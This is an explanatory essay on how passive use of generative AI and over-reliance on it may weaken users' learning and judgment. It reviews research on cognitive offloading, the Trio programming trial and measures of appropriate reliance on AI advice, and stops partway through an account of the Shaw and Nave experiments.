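# Passive use of generative AI and over-reliance on it: the risks to users' thinking and how to measure them

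## The argument for concern and the ideas it rests on

Generative AI systems are programs that produce text, code, images and other work on request, and many people now use them to study, write and make decisions. Suppose two students use one for the same statistics assignment. The first attempts each step herself, asks why a method fits and checks what the AI produces, while the second pastes in the question and copies out the answer. Both hand in correct, clearly written analyses and earn the same grade, and their teacher can't tell from the assignments which student worked in which way. A week later, the teacher gives each of them a similar problem to solve without a computer. The first student works through it, but the second can't get started.

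The second student is using AI passively, which means taking its output with little mental work of their own. A related concern is over-reliance, which means relying on AI more than the situation warrants, either by accepting wrong output or by depending on its help in a way that makes users lose an ability they need. *Protecting Human Cognition in the Age of AI* (Singh, Guan and colleagues, 2025) identifies both as significant risks to users' thinking. The argument for this claim draws mostly on psychology that predates chatbots.

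### Offloading, learning and the feeling of learning

People have long used tools to do part of a mental task, which is a form of cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define the term as physical action that reduces the mental demands of a task, such as tilting your head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder. Typing a question into a chatbot also fits this definition.

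Offloading can help people complete a task but leave them remembering less of it. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) had 172 students copy arrangements of twelve pictures on a tablet that showed either the original or the copy, never both at once. Students could memorise several pictures at each look or keep flipping back to the original. For half of them, the original took two seconds to appear. These students flipped back less and memorised more. They did worse at the copying than the other students, but better on a later, unannounced memory test.

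Two further experiments, also with 172 people each, complicate the result. Offloading still hurt participants' memory when they knew about the test and could work as they liked. But when participants had to offload as much as possible, those who knew a test was coming made up for almost all of the memory loss. Trying to remember can therefore undo much of the damage, though knowing about a test doesn't guarantee it.

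The copying task separates learning from performance, which a grade does not distinguish. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as relatively permanent changes in knowledge or behaviour that let people remember something much later and apply it in new settings. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or just after it. The paper reviews decades of experiments in which the two diverged, including some in which whatever helped one harmed the other.

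The experiment most similar to the case of the two students is probably a joystick study that Baker published in 1968. Participants practised tracking a target, and some had another person physically guide their movements. The guided group did better in training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later, the unguided group did better, and the guided group had retained no more than people who had only watched.

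Roediger and Karpicke found a similar effect with reading. They had people study short passages, then either reread them or try to recall them without feedback. The rereaders remembered more five minutes later, but the people who had practised recall remembered more after two days and after a week, even though they had gone back over only the 70 percent or so they could recall.

Robert Bjork calls conditions like these desirable difficulties. They slow people down during practice but leave them knowing more afterwards. To explain this, he and Elizabeth Bjork proposed in 1992 that each memory has a retrieval strength, or how easily it comes to mind at the time, and a storage strength, or how firmly it connects to everything else the person knows. The higher the retrieval strength during practice, the less storage strength the practice adds. If they are right, a student gains little from going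 over an answer that is already on the screen.

Difficulty has no value in itself, though. Soderstrom and Bjork note that a difficulty stops being desirable when the learner can't overcome it. A hint that gets a stuck student moving again may not reduce what she learns, so the argument for concern can't rest on the claim that saving effort always harms learning.

To notice that he had learned so little, the second student would need metacognition, the ability to watch and steer his own thinking. Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2012), in *Self-regulated Learning*, divide it into monitoring (judging what one knows) and control (deciding what to study, how, and when to stop). Good control depends on accurate monitoring, but people tend to judge what they know by how easy things feel. In one experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, people studying word pairs predicted about the same recall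 whether their test was due immediately, in a day or in a week, but their actual recall fell steeply as the delay grew.

Having the answer in view makes this worse, because the answer seems more obvious than it will when only the question is there. Bjork and colleagues use the example of an airline life vest. Putting one on and inflating it once would prepare a frequent flier for an emergency better than all the demonstrations they have sat through, however familiar those have become.

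Metacognition also affects how much people choose to offload. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, report that people's offloading choices are systematically biased, and that these biases are associated with misjudgements of their own ability.

### What a trial can show, and how big an effect is

Students who rely heavily on a tool may have differed from other students before they started using it, for example by being weaker, busier or less interested. Comparing the two groups would mix those differences with the tool's effects. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning treatments at random. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so a later gap too big for chance to explain is evidence that the treatment caused it.

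Research on mathematics practice offers a good example and also tests a desirable difficulty. *The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning* (Rohrer and Taylor, 2007) found that college students who practised different kinds of problem in mixed order solved fewer during practice, but did far better on a test a week later, than students who practised one kind at a time. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (Rohrer, Dedrick and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 54 seventh-grade classes in Florida, with 787 students, to either mixed worksheets or worksheets with the same problems sorted by type. After about four months of worksheets, all the students completed the same review sheet, and a month later they took an unannounced test.

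The mixed classes averaged 61 percent and the others 38, according to the funder's summary, the Institute of Education Sciences' *An Efficacy Study of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (2016). Whether a 23-point gap is large depends on how widely students' scores vary. Cohen's d accounts for this by dividing the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual scores typically lie from the average. The summary gives d as 0.83, which implies a standard deviation of about 27.7 points (23 ÷ 0.83). If the scores followed a bell curve, the average student in the mixed classes scored higher than about 80 percent of students in the others. By the usual convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A negative d means the treated group did worse.

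The Florida trial found a large effect, but in only one school district. Matlen's *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (2026) gives preliminary results from a wider test of the same idea, with 813 students in eight districts working on a digital platform. The effect was 0.18 (on Hedges' g, a measure closely related to d), which puts the average student in the mixed classes ahead of only about 57 percent of students in the other classes. If mixing made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twenty. Mixing may well help, but at least in this form it seems to help much less than the Florida trial suggested.

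### What earlier tools did

*Children Show More Selective Cognitive Offloading After First Being Compelled to Offload* traces the worry about relying on external aids back to Socrates, who feared that writing would "implant forgetfulness" in people's souls. The best-known modern version concerns search engines. *Google effects on memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) reported that people who expected to be able to look information up later recalled less of it but better remembered where to find it.

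One of that study's four experiments suggested that hard trivia questions make people think of the internet, because afterwards they were slower to name the ink colour of words like "Google". A large replication project failed to reproduce this effect in 2018. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* (Hesselmann, 2020) used a design closer to the original and also failed to reproduce it. Neither retested the finding about recall. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, did question that finding, pointing out that the experiments didn't involve the internet at all and that writing the facts in a notebook might have had the same effect.

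Gong and Yang (2024), in a meta-analysis also called *Google effects on memory*, pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles and found a moderate average effect. That average is hard to interpret because the individual results range from −0.85 to 4.38 and cover outcomes as different as brain recordings and people's confidence in their own memory.

The worry about satellite navigation concerns wayfinding. In *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) cite work linking GPS use to weaker spatial memory and to less processing in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that supports memory and navigation. They gathered 937 papers on all kinds of digital technology, but they looked only for harms and did not grade the quality of the studies, so their review cannot establish the net effect. Even so, they report that broader reviews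 concluded that digital media's overall effect on cognitive performance is often trivial and that fears of "digital dementia" are vastly overstated.

These tools left most of the thinking to the user. Singh and colleagues describe a novice programmer who is stuck. If she searches the web, she has to read several sources, work out which apply to her problem, and compare the solutions. A language model can do all of that for her and provide working code. She then risks losing practice in analysing and judging, which is different from forgetting a fact she could look up again.

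Žnidarič and colleagues see the same shift across the literature. Research on older technologies mostly describes problems with attention and memory, while the early work on AI points to an erosion of higher-order thinking, which they describe as hypothesized. Only 21 of the 584 empirical papers they reviewed were about AI, and those relied heavily on self-reports. The findings on earlier tools make the concern about AI reasonable, but they fall far short of showing that it is correct.

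### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument for concern runs like this:

1. People build their abilities, and keep them, by exercising them.
2. Passive use of AI leaves those abilities unexercised.
3. Much of people's use of AI is passive.
4. The effort they save does not go into something as valuable.
5. What people can do unaided still matters.

If all five are true, such use will leave people thinking worse in ways that matter. The argument depends on all five, so someone who rejects the conclusion only has to show that one of them is weak.

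The first premise has the most evidence behind it, but the practice experiments mainly support the claim that practice builds skills, not the claim that it is needed to keep them. Theorists disagree about the second claim. Edward Thorndike's law of disuse, from 1914, held that memories decay without use and can vanish altogether. In the Bjorks' newer theory, memories never lose their storage strength, but people can lose access to them and later regain it. If that also holds for whole skills, an accountant who has let software do her reasoning for five years could recover her skill with practice, while a student who never learned to do that reasoning would have no skill to recover. The argument for concern would then be much stronger for beginners than for experts.

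Offloading alone doesn't establish the second premise, since some people offloaded everything and still remembered it. The premise holds only if users do little with the material after the tool has processed it. The third premise concerns how often that happens. No laboratory task can settle this, because an experimenter who tells people how to use a tool doesn't learn how they use it at home. Someone could fully accept the first two premises and still think the problem is small because they believe most people question and check what they get.

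Defenders of AI can make their strongest objection to the fourth premise. Offloading frees mental capacity, and Grinschgl and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who had offloaded one set of information did better on unrelated tasks afterwards. *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* extends the point to chatbots, suggesting that a reader who gets an outline of a dense article may have more attention left for comparing its claims and checking its assumptions. But the reader could equally use that attention for the next email, or rest instead. Experiments can't determine whether rest is worth as much as the practice it replaced.

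The fifth premise also involves a value judgement. Few people would mind losing their memory for phone numbers, and if AI were always available and always right, they might not mind losing many other abilities either. The premise is harder to dismiss for abilities that people need to use AI well. The second student, for example, can't tell whether the chatbot's statistics are wrong, because checking them takes the knowledge he skipped learning.

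## What makes use passive or active

Researchers need to decide what counts as passive use before they can test the premises about it. The two statistics students were easy to tell apart because she did nearly all of the thinking and he did nearly none. Most people fall in between. A student might paste in a question, get stuck on the second line of the answer, ask what it means and then copy out the rest. Most of that is passive, but asking about the second line is active use, which means questioning, explaining, deciding or checking for oneself while using AI.

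Researchers have classified use as passive or active by what people visibly do, by whether they meet the conditions for careful thought, and by the kinds of requests they make. These methods often classify the same person differently.

### What people visibly do

*The ICAP Framework* (Chi and Wylie, 2014) sorts engagement into four modes (passive, active, constructive and interactive) based on what students do, because teachers can see that but can't see what students are thinking. A student who only reads a textbook is in the passive mode. In the active mode, she also does something physical that focuses her attention on part of the text, such as underlining a sentence or copying out a step of a solution. In the constructive mode, she produces something that goes beyond the text, such as an explanation in her own words. In the interactive mode, she has a conversation in which both partners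 contribute their own ideas and take turns often enough to build on each other's.

ICAP's "active" mode includes copying and underlining, which take much less thought than questioning or checking an AI's answer. Most of what people would call active use of a chatbot belongs in ICAP's constructive and interactive modes.

Whether an activity is constructive also depends on what the material already contains. A student who draws a diagram for a physics problem that lacks one is being constructive, but if she copies one from the book, she is only in the active mode. A student who asks a chatbot for the diagram, the explanation and the plan has much less left to construct.

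Chi and Wylie link each mode to a different change in what people know. In the passive mode, they propose, people store new information separately from what they already knew. In the active mode they connect the two, in the constructive mode they infer something new, and in the interactive mode they also draw on their partner's inferences. They give the example of a student who stored what she had read about blood clotting without using it to correct her old idea of how cuts heal. She could explain that platelets form a scab, but when asked for her own theory of how a cut heals, she answered that the heart stops sending blood to the damaged vessel.

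Chi and Wylie predict that people learn more with each step from passive to interactive. In *Questioning central assumptions of the ICAP framework*, Thurn, Edelsbrunner and colleagues (2023) question both this ranking and the assumption that teachers can observe engagement. *Probing boundary conditions of Productive Failure*, a study of young students solving problems together, found no clear advantage for the interactive mode. Chi and Wylie themselves treat behaviour as an imperfect guide to thought. A student who looks passive may be silently explaining the lecture to herself, and one who appears to be writing a summary may just be deleting sentences and copying the rest.

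Chi and Wylie allow a computer program to be the partner in an interactive conversation, as long as its replies are relevant and the student contributes ideas too. But a chatbot's long, thoughtful replies can make an exchange look much more thoughtful than the student's half of it was. Zhuang, Bakharia and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Task*, therefore judged whole conversations mainly by what the students wrote. They studied university students using AI assistants built into their coursework. They classified asking "what is the correct answer?" as passive, asking what a particular piece of notation meant as active, and reasoning aloud about why a higher price would increase supply as constructive.

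Of 829 conversations, 37 percent were passive, 27 percent active, 14 percent constructive and 13 percent interactive. The rest were off-topic. These figures exclude another 1,894 conversations in which students sent only ready-made prompts, which the scheme automatically classes as passive. Including them raises the passive share to 81 percent (2,204 of 2,723). Anyone measuring passive use has to decide how to count people who click a feedback button, because they may or may not think hard about the response.

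The task also made a large difference. Among the 829 conversations, 59 percent of those in which students reviewed each other's work were passive, compared with 26 percent of those in which they created their own study materials.

In *RelianceScope*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) focused on what happens after the reply. They adapted ICAP by rating a student's request separately from the student's use of the answer. Each can be passive, active or constructive, which gives nine combinations. They dropped the interactive mode because they thought it fitted this kind of task poorly. Their scheme can distinguish a student who asks a precise question but pastes in the answer unread from one who asks a vague question but reworks the answer thoroughly.

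One study looked at 79 students learning a web programming tool with a chatbot. In 44 percent of the exchanges, students were passive both in what they asked and in how they used the answer, often pasting the assignment's instructions into the chat and the chatbot's code into their editor. Students who more often asked specific questions but took the answers as given did worse on a later test, while those who more often made vague requests but adapted the answers did better. This suggests that how students use an answer matters more than how they ask for it. The evidence is weak, though, because the other seven combinations of request and use showed no clear relationship with scores, and the average score was 9 out of 10.

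The two schemes differ on copying. Jin and colleagues class retyping an AI's code, character by character, as passive. Chi and Wylie class copying solution steps as active, but only when the action focuses attention, and a person can retype code without paying attention to it.

### Dewey's conditions for reflective thought

Singh and colleagues propose to identify passive use of AI by which of five mental prerequisites for reflective thought are unmet. In reflective thought, a person consciously evaluates the evidence for a belief. The prerequisites come from *How We Think* (1910) by the American philosopher John Dewey.

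Reflection starts with doubt. Dewey's example was a traveller at a fork in an unfamiliar road, who must either guess or look for evidence. People who consult a chatbot usually have some doubt already, but Singh and colleagues are more concerned about the doubts that would have come next. Someone working through a problem alone keeps finding things that don't fit, and a complete answer that arrives in seconds may prevent many of those later doubts.

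People also need prior knowledge and experience to draw on. Dewey thought any possible solution came from these, so he considered it futile to tell people to think about something they had no experience of. Singh and colleagues treat this background as something beginners often lack, and suggest tools that would link new information to what a learner already knows. They do not describe chatbots as damaging it. But chatbots do change how much it matters, because someone with no relevant knowledge can now get a finished solution anyway.

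The person must then keep examining the idea, which Dewey called active and persistent consideration. Singh and colleagues argue that chatbots tend to agree with what users already believe and may keep discussions superficial. If so, users have less reason to consider other views.

While thinking a question through, a person has to suspend judgment and put up with what Dewey called "mental unrest and disturbance". Chatbots tend to answer confidently and often don't indicate how uncertain an answer is. This makes the answer more persuasive and gives the person a quick way to end the discomfort.

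Finally, reflection requires people to connect related ideas and evaluate them, but a chatbot's answer comes with the connections already made. Readers who can follow the answer may believe they understand the subject when their grasp of it is superficial, and they may not think through an explanation even when the answer includes one.

This approach can separate people whom ICAP would put together, such as two students reading the same answer when only one wonders whether it's true. But Singh and colleagues base their account on a review of other research and don't try out the test they propose. The test would be hard to apply to a chat log, which doesn't record doubt unless the user types it. Singh and colleagues also don't say how many prerequisites a person can miss before the use becomes passive.

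Prior knowledge is an especially poor sign of active use. It would be odd to call a complete beginner passive if she questions each step and checks it against a textbook, and an expert can still paste in an answer without reading it. Prior knowledge seems to affect whether thinking succeeds more than whether a person is thinking at all. The other four signs work better.

### What people ask for

Requests are the easiest to classify because every chat log contains them. *Three Pathways of Student-AI Interaction* (Zahra, 2026) describes three ways students use AI. In Passive Review, they accept its output with minimal scrutiny. In Direct Question, they ask it to fill a particular gap in their knowledge and check the answer superficially. In Strategic Dialogue, they present their own reasoning, ask the AI to challenge it, and question the reply.

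Zahra applied this model to 50 messages from 14 students in a research methods course and classed 46 percent as Passive Review, 18 percent as Direct Question and 36 percent as Strategic Dialogue. A second coder agreed on the category for 68 percent of the messages. The study didn't measure learning, so it can't show whether students on one path learn more than students on another.

Its coding rules also show a problem with judging people by their messages. A message that thanks the AI or describes the assignment counts as Passive Review. Zahra used GPT-5 as a third coder, and it classified 28 percent of the messages as students submitting completed work and asking whether the calculations were right. The human coders had split these messages between two kinds of request, one of which counts as Passive Review. So a student who did every calculation herself and then asked the AI to check her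 work could end up in the same category as one who had done nothing.

What people ask for can still help show whether their use is passive or active. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant improved unaided test scores. Most of the benefit went to people who had asked the assistant for explanations. People who had it write for them did not keep their gains after the assistant was taken away. Liu and colleagues likewise found that harm to later unaided work was mostly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

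In these cases, whether use is passive seems to depend on whether the AI takes over the practice itself. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) distinguishes programmers who substitute AI for practice from those who use it to complement practice, and notes that both can produce the same AI-assisted output while differing in skill. This distinction is close to what people worry about, but researchers can't define passive use by the skill that results. If they counted use as passive whenever people failed to learn, passive use would harm learning by definition and no experiment could show otherwise. Researchers need to classify the use before they test people's skill.

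### The Trio trial

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who programmed in Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. More than half had been programming for at least seven years. A random half got an AI assistant in a chat window. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could see their code and could write complete, correct solutions on request. Both groups could search the web.

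Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two programs. One was a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and the other retrieved records and handled missing ones. They then took a 14-question quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors in code, work out what code did and explain the ideas behind Trio. Some people in early pilots had used AI when told not to, so the researchers had moved to a platform where they could record screens.

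The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the trial. The widely quoted "17% lower" is therefore a gap in percentage points, though the paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.738, which means that if scores followed a bell curve, the average person without AI did better than about 77 percent of the people with it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in a hundred.

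The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of its members spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. Everyone with AI completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time, but the group without AI learned more.

Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had to deal with their own mistakes. The typical participant in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and some of those errors were hard to fix without understanding how Trio works. The largest gap on the quiz was in the questions about finding errors, which fits this explanation, but the trial didn't test it separately.

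Some critics think the task was a poor model of real work. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke accepts that people learn less when they hand a problem to AI, but disputes the result on speed. About half of the AI users retyped some of the AI's code. He calculates that the AI users were 25 percent faster when those who mostly retyped are excluded. Retyping is unusual, so the trial is probably a poor guide to how much time AI saves programmers who paste code or let the AI edit their files.

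Goedecke also points out that GPT-4o was already an old model at the time of the trial. A better model might well have saved time for the people who got stuck. It is less clear that it would have raised their quiz scores, because GPT-4o could already write both solutions, and the people who let it do so learned little.

The incentives were artificial too. Participants received a flat fee, were told to work as fast as possible and had no reason to expect to use Trio again, although they knew a quiz was coming. These conditions applied to both groups, but only one group had an assistant that could finish the work. The results probably apply more to people in a hurry than to people trying to learn. Another objection, from Engineer's Codex, is that the quiz left out writing code, the skill AI helps with most. Shen and Tamkin omitted it because small syntax errors would have affected the scores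 and are easy to fix with AI or a web search. Their result is about understanding Trio and finding errors in code that uses it.

Goedecke argues that people who learn less from each task might still learn more overall if they complete more tasks. In his example, AI users learn 75 percent as much per task, which is roughly the ratio of the two groups' quiz scores. They would then need to complete a third more tasks in the same time to keep up. Saving two minutes in 25 would allow only about 9 percent more. His own estimate of the speed-up would bring them much closer to keeping up. But a quiz on one library is a crude measure of what someone learns in a job, and Goedecke doesn't claim to know whether AI users would learn more overall.

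### Six ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
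| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| AI delegation | Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Progressive reliance | Asked one or two questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The four people who delegated and the two who generated code and then asked about it began in almost the same way. Both groups got the AI to write the solution and put it into their files. Only the second group then asked follow-up questions to check that they understood, so any method that judges people by their first request, or by who wrote the code, will wrongly group them with the passive users.

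The debuggers, by contrast, looked busy. They sent between five and 15 messages each and took longer than anyone else, but the AI diagnosed the errors. By Chi and Wylie's rules, these conversations weren't interactive, because only one partner contributed ideas. Under the version of ICAP that Zhuang and colleagues use, reporting a specific error would still count as active, one step above a generic request for the answer. Yet the debuggers got the lowest scores, below even the people who simply handed over the work.

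Zhuang and colleagues also found that activity and engagement can differ. When students used an assistant to help write multiple-choice questions, those who engaged more deeply in the conversation tended to get better ratings from their peers, however often they moved from the chat back to the task. But the ratings were for work done with AI, so they don't show what the students learned.

Asking for an explanation doesn't guarantee a good quiz score either. Of the 25 AI users with usable recordings, 21 asked for at least one, including many who went on to score badly. The conceptual inquirers differed in that they then wrote their own programs and resolved the errors they ran into. Little of that effort would appear in a chat log. Retyping took visible effort, but the people who did it scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted.

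The four people in the progressive group were active at first and passive later. They did badly on the quiz largely because they hadn't mastered any of the concepts in the second task, which they had handed over to the AI. The comparison is useful because the same people did both tasks, though the second may also have been harder. It also suggests that "passive user" is a misleading label, since a person can switch from active to passive use within half an hour.

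These results come from very small groups of people who chose their own way of working. The 86 percent is the average of two people, and replacing one of them could change it a lot. The causation may also run the other way. Someone who has grasped the basics of Trio can ask good questions about it, while someone who is lost may have little to do except paste in errors. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the analysis doesn't establish a causal link between the patterns and learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* notes that the comparison within Contractor and Reyes's experiment has the same weakness, because researchers decided who got AI but not how people used it.

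Engaged users may have lost something too, even though the 12 people in the top three patterns averaged about 69 percent, slightly more than the group without AI. The other 12 AI users averaged about 33 percent. If the top 12 were the stronger half of the AI group, they should be compared with the stronger half of the group without AI, who must have averaged more than 67 percent. To find out whether engaged users lost anything, researchers would have to assign people at random to different ways of using AI and make sure they kept to them.

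### Experts and agents

A statistician who has made the same kind of chart hundreds of times might ask an AI for the code, glance at the result and move on. She has no real doubt about the chart, adds nothing to the answer and asks for a finished product, so her use would count as passive by most of the tests above. That seems right, since she thought very little about the chart, but it doesn't follow that she has lost anything she needs.

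Jin and colleagues deal with this by also recording, for each exchange, whether the person already knows the material and whether it is what they are there to learn. In a statistics class that uses Python, for example, the meaning of a p-value is central and Python is only a tool. A student could reasonably have the AI write the code and save her effort for understanding the p-value. The programming students in their study didn't save their effort in this way. They were about as passive with central material they hadn't yet learned as with central material they already knew.

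Singh and colleagues cite an argument that experts are well placed to delegate lower-level work because they know enough to give good instructions. They add that experts need practice to stay expert. Expertise can also be narrow. In the Trio trial, even a programmer with ten years' experience was a beginner at Trio, and people without AI scored higher on average at every level of programming experience, although some of these groups were tiny. Anthropic suggests that AI may speed up work that uses skills people already have but hinder them from learning new ones, and says this needs more research.

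AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, make it even harder to tell passive use from active use. Suppose two people each give an agent a single instruction and get back a day's worth of programming. One typed a sentence, while the other spent an hour deciding what the program should do, which compromises to accept and how to tell whether it worked, then wrote two pages. Both sent one message asking for a finished product, so classifying them by their requests would put them in the same group. Chi and Wylie count making a plan as constructive, which correctly separates the two. The planner may also have met all of Dewey's conditions before she started writing.

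Use of generative AI is active or passive only with respect to a particular piece of thinking. A programmer who spends an hour planning a program and then has AI write it has thought about the design but hardly at all about the code. Her use is active for the design and passive for the code, and the planning may not help her much if she later has to find an error on line 400.

Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than chat assistants do, though they didn't test this. Some of their participants reread the instructions and rewrote their questions before sending them, which may have helped them understand the task, and an agent requires less of this. Anthropic's *AI fluency index*, a study of 9,830 conversations with its Claude chatbot from January 2026, offers a little indirect evidence for their prediction. When the AI produced something like an app or a document, users were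 3.1 percentage points less likely to question its reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.

Those users may have checked the output elsewhere, by running the app or reading the document on paper. Similarly, either of the two people with agents could spend the evening testing the program and figuring out how it works, or could forward it to a client unopened, and the chat log would be the same.

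## When relying on AI becomes over-reliance

If someone forwards an AI agent's program to a client without opening it and the program is broken, they have over-relied on AI in the most familiar sense, by accepting wrong output. Even if the program works, they may have over-relied in the other sense, by relying on correct output and so losing or never developing an ability, as the statistics student did.

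These problems need different tests. Researchers can detect accepted errors while people are using the AI by comparing their answers with the correct ones, but to detect a lost ability they have to take the AI away. Researchers have also studied accepted errors for longer. Since the 1990s, psychologists have used the term "automation bias" for the mistakes people make when they follow a machine's wrong advice, or do nothing because the machine gave no warning.

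### Counting good and bad reliance

When a person consults an AI that gives a definite answer, there are four possible outcomes.

| | User follows the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate override |

Researchers can turn the two kinds of mistake into rates:

- Over-reliance rate = wrong answers followed ÷ all wrong answers consulted
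- Under-reliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers consulted

The share of an AI's advice that a user follows doesn't distinguish appropriate reliance from over-reliance. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. One user follows exactly those 80 answers, while another follows 60 of them and all 20 wrong ones. Both follow 80 percent of the advice, but the second user accepts every error and rejects a quarter of the right answers.

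Even the separate rates don't account for what people would have answered alone. Suppose Ana and Ben each get ten wrong answers from an AI and accept eight of them. Ana would have got all ten questions right by herself, and Ben would have got them all wrong. Both have an over-reliance rate of 80 percent, but Ana lost eight correct answers by accepting the AI's, and Ben lost none.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards. They then calculate two measures:

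- Relative AI reliance = times the user started out wrong, got right advice and switched to it ÷ all times the user started out wrong and got right advice
- Relative self-reliance = times the user started out right, got wrong advice and stayed right ÷ all times the user started out right and got wrong advice

Both measures range from 0 to 1, and someone who always knew whether to believe the AI would score 1 on each. Ana's relative self-reliance is 0.2. Ben has no score because he never had a right answer to give up. Without knowing users' first answers, a researcher couldn't tell Ana from Ben, or a person the AI had corrected from one who had agreed with it all along. For the same reason, the measures leave out every case where the user and the AI start with the same answer.

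Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI misjudged half of them. In this task, under-reliance was a bigger problem than over-reliance. People who saw only the AI's verdict switched to its correct answer 30 percent of the time when their own first answer was wrong, and they kept a correct first answer 72 percent of the time when the AI was wrong.

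Asking for a first answer may have contributed to that result, since people may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have committed to. Outside experiments, few people write down an answer before they open a chatbot. The measures therefore work best for showing how advice affects people who have already thought about a question, and they may understate how often everyone else defers to it.

Researchers don't agree on the vocabulary of over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review of reliance measures, compares three main views of what counts as appropriate reliance. When someone starts out wrong and switches to the AI's right answer, this is "correct AI reliance" in one scheme in the review and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. Anyone comparing studies of over-reliance has to check which outcomes each one counted.

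### Following too often, or at the wrong times

All of these measures score a decision by its outcome, which isn't always fair. Suppose an AI is right nine times in ten, its errors look just like its right answers, and the user alone is right half the time. Her best policy is to follow the AI every time, but that gives her an over-reliance rate of 100 percent. Schemmer and colleagues accept this point about errors with no detectable pattern, and they designed their measures for tasks in which people have some chance of spotting the errors.

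*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contradiction that results from judging reliance by outcomes. When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. But often most of their mistakes come from accepting the AI's wrong answers, which seems to mean that they relied on it too much.

Guo and colleagues separate how often people follow the AI from whether they follow it at the right times. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that they choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker, who makes the best use of the available information about whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right in each case. A person over-relies if their level is higher than this and under-relies if it is lower.

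They then compare four scores:

- R₀ is the score from always following the AI or always following oneself, whichever is better.
- R is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- Rₘ is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as this person does.
- B is the person's actual score.

From these they calculate two kinds of loss:

- Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)
- Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

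Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right on 45 of the 50 questions of a kind it is good at, and on 15 of the 50 of a kind it is bad at. A user who always followed the AI would get 60 right, so R₀ is 60. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI only on the first kind and gets 80 right: 45 from following the AI, and 35 from keeping the user's answer on the second kind.

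The user follows the AI 70 times, on 40 questions of the kind it is good at and 30 of the kind it is bad at. If her choices are otherwise random, she can expect about 60 right answers. The best anyone could do while following it 70 times is 72. Her reliance loss is (80 − 72) ÷ 20, or 0.4, and her discrimination loss is (72 − 60) ÷ 20, or 0.6. The two losses add up to 1, so she gets none of the benefit she could have had from thinking about which answers to follow.

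Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on law school admission questions. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but nearly all of their lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions rather than from following it too often. Telling them to trust AI less would therefore have done little good, since they needed to know when it was likely to fail.

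The ideal score is hard to estimate because each question in such an experiment is different, so nobody can observe how often the AI is right on others exactly like it. Guo and colleagues' main estimate assumes the ideal decision-maker has the benefit of hindsight, which overstates what a real person could achieve. They report that their conclusions also held under a more cautious estimate that groups similar questions together.

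### Shaw and Nave's experiments

Unlike those two experiments, the ones in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) gave people a chatbot they could consult or ignore. Shaw and Nave secretly controlled whether it was right. Their three experiments included 1,372 people and 9,593 trials in total, counting a small extra online sample.

Participants solved seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

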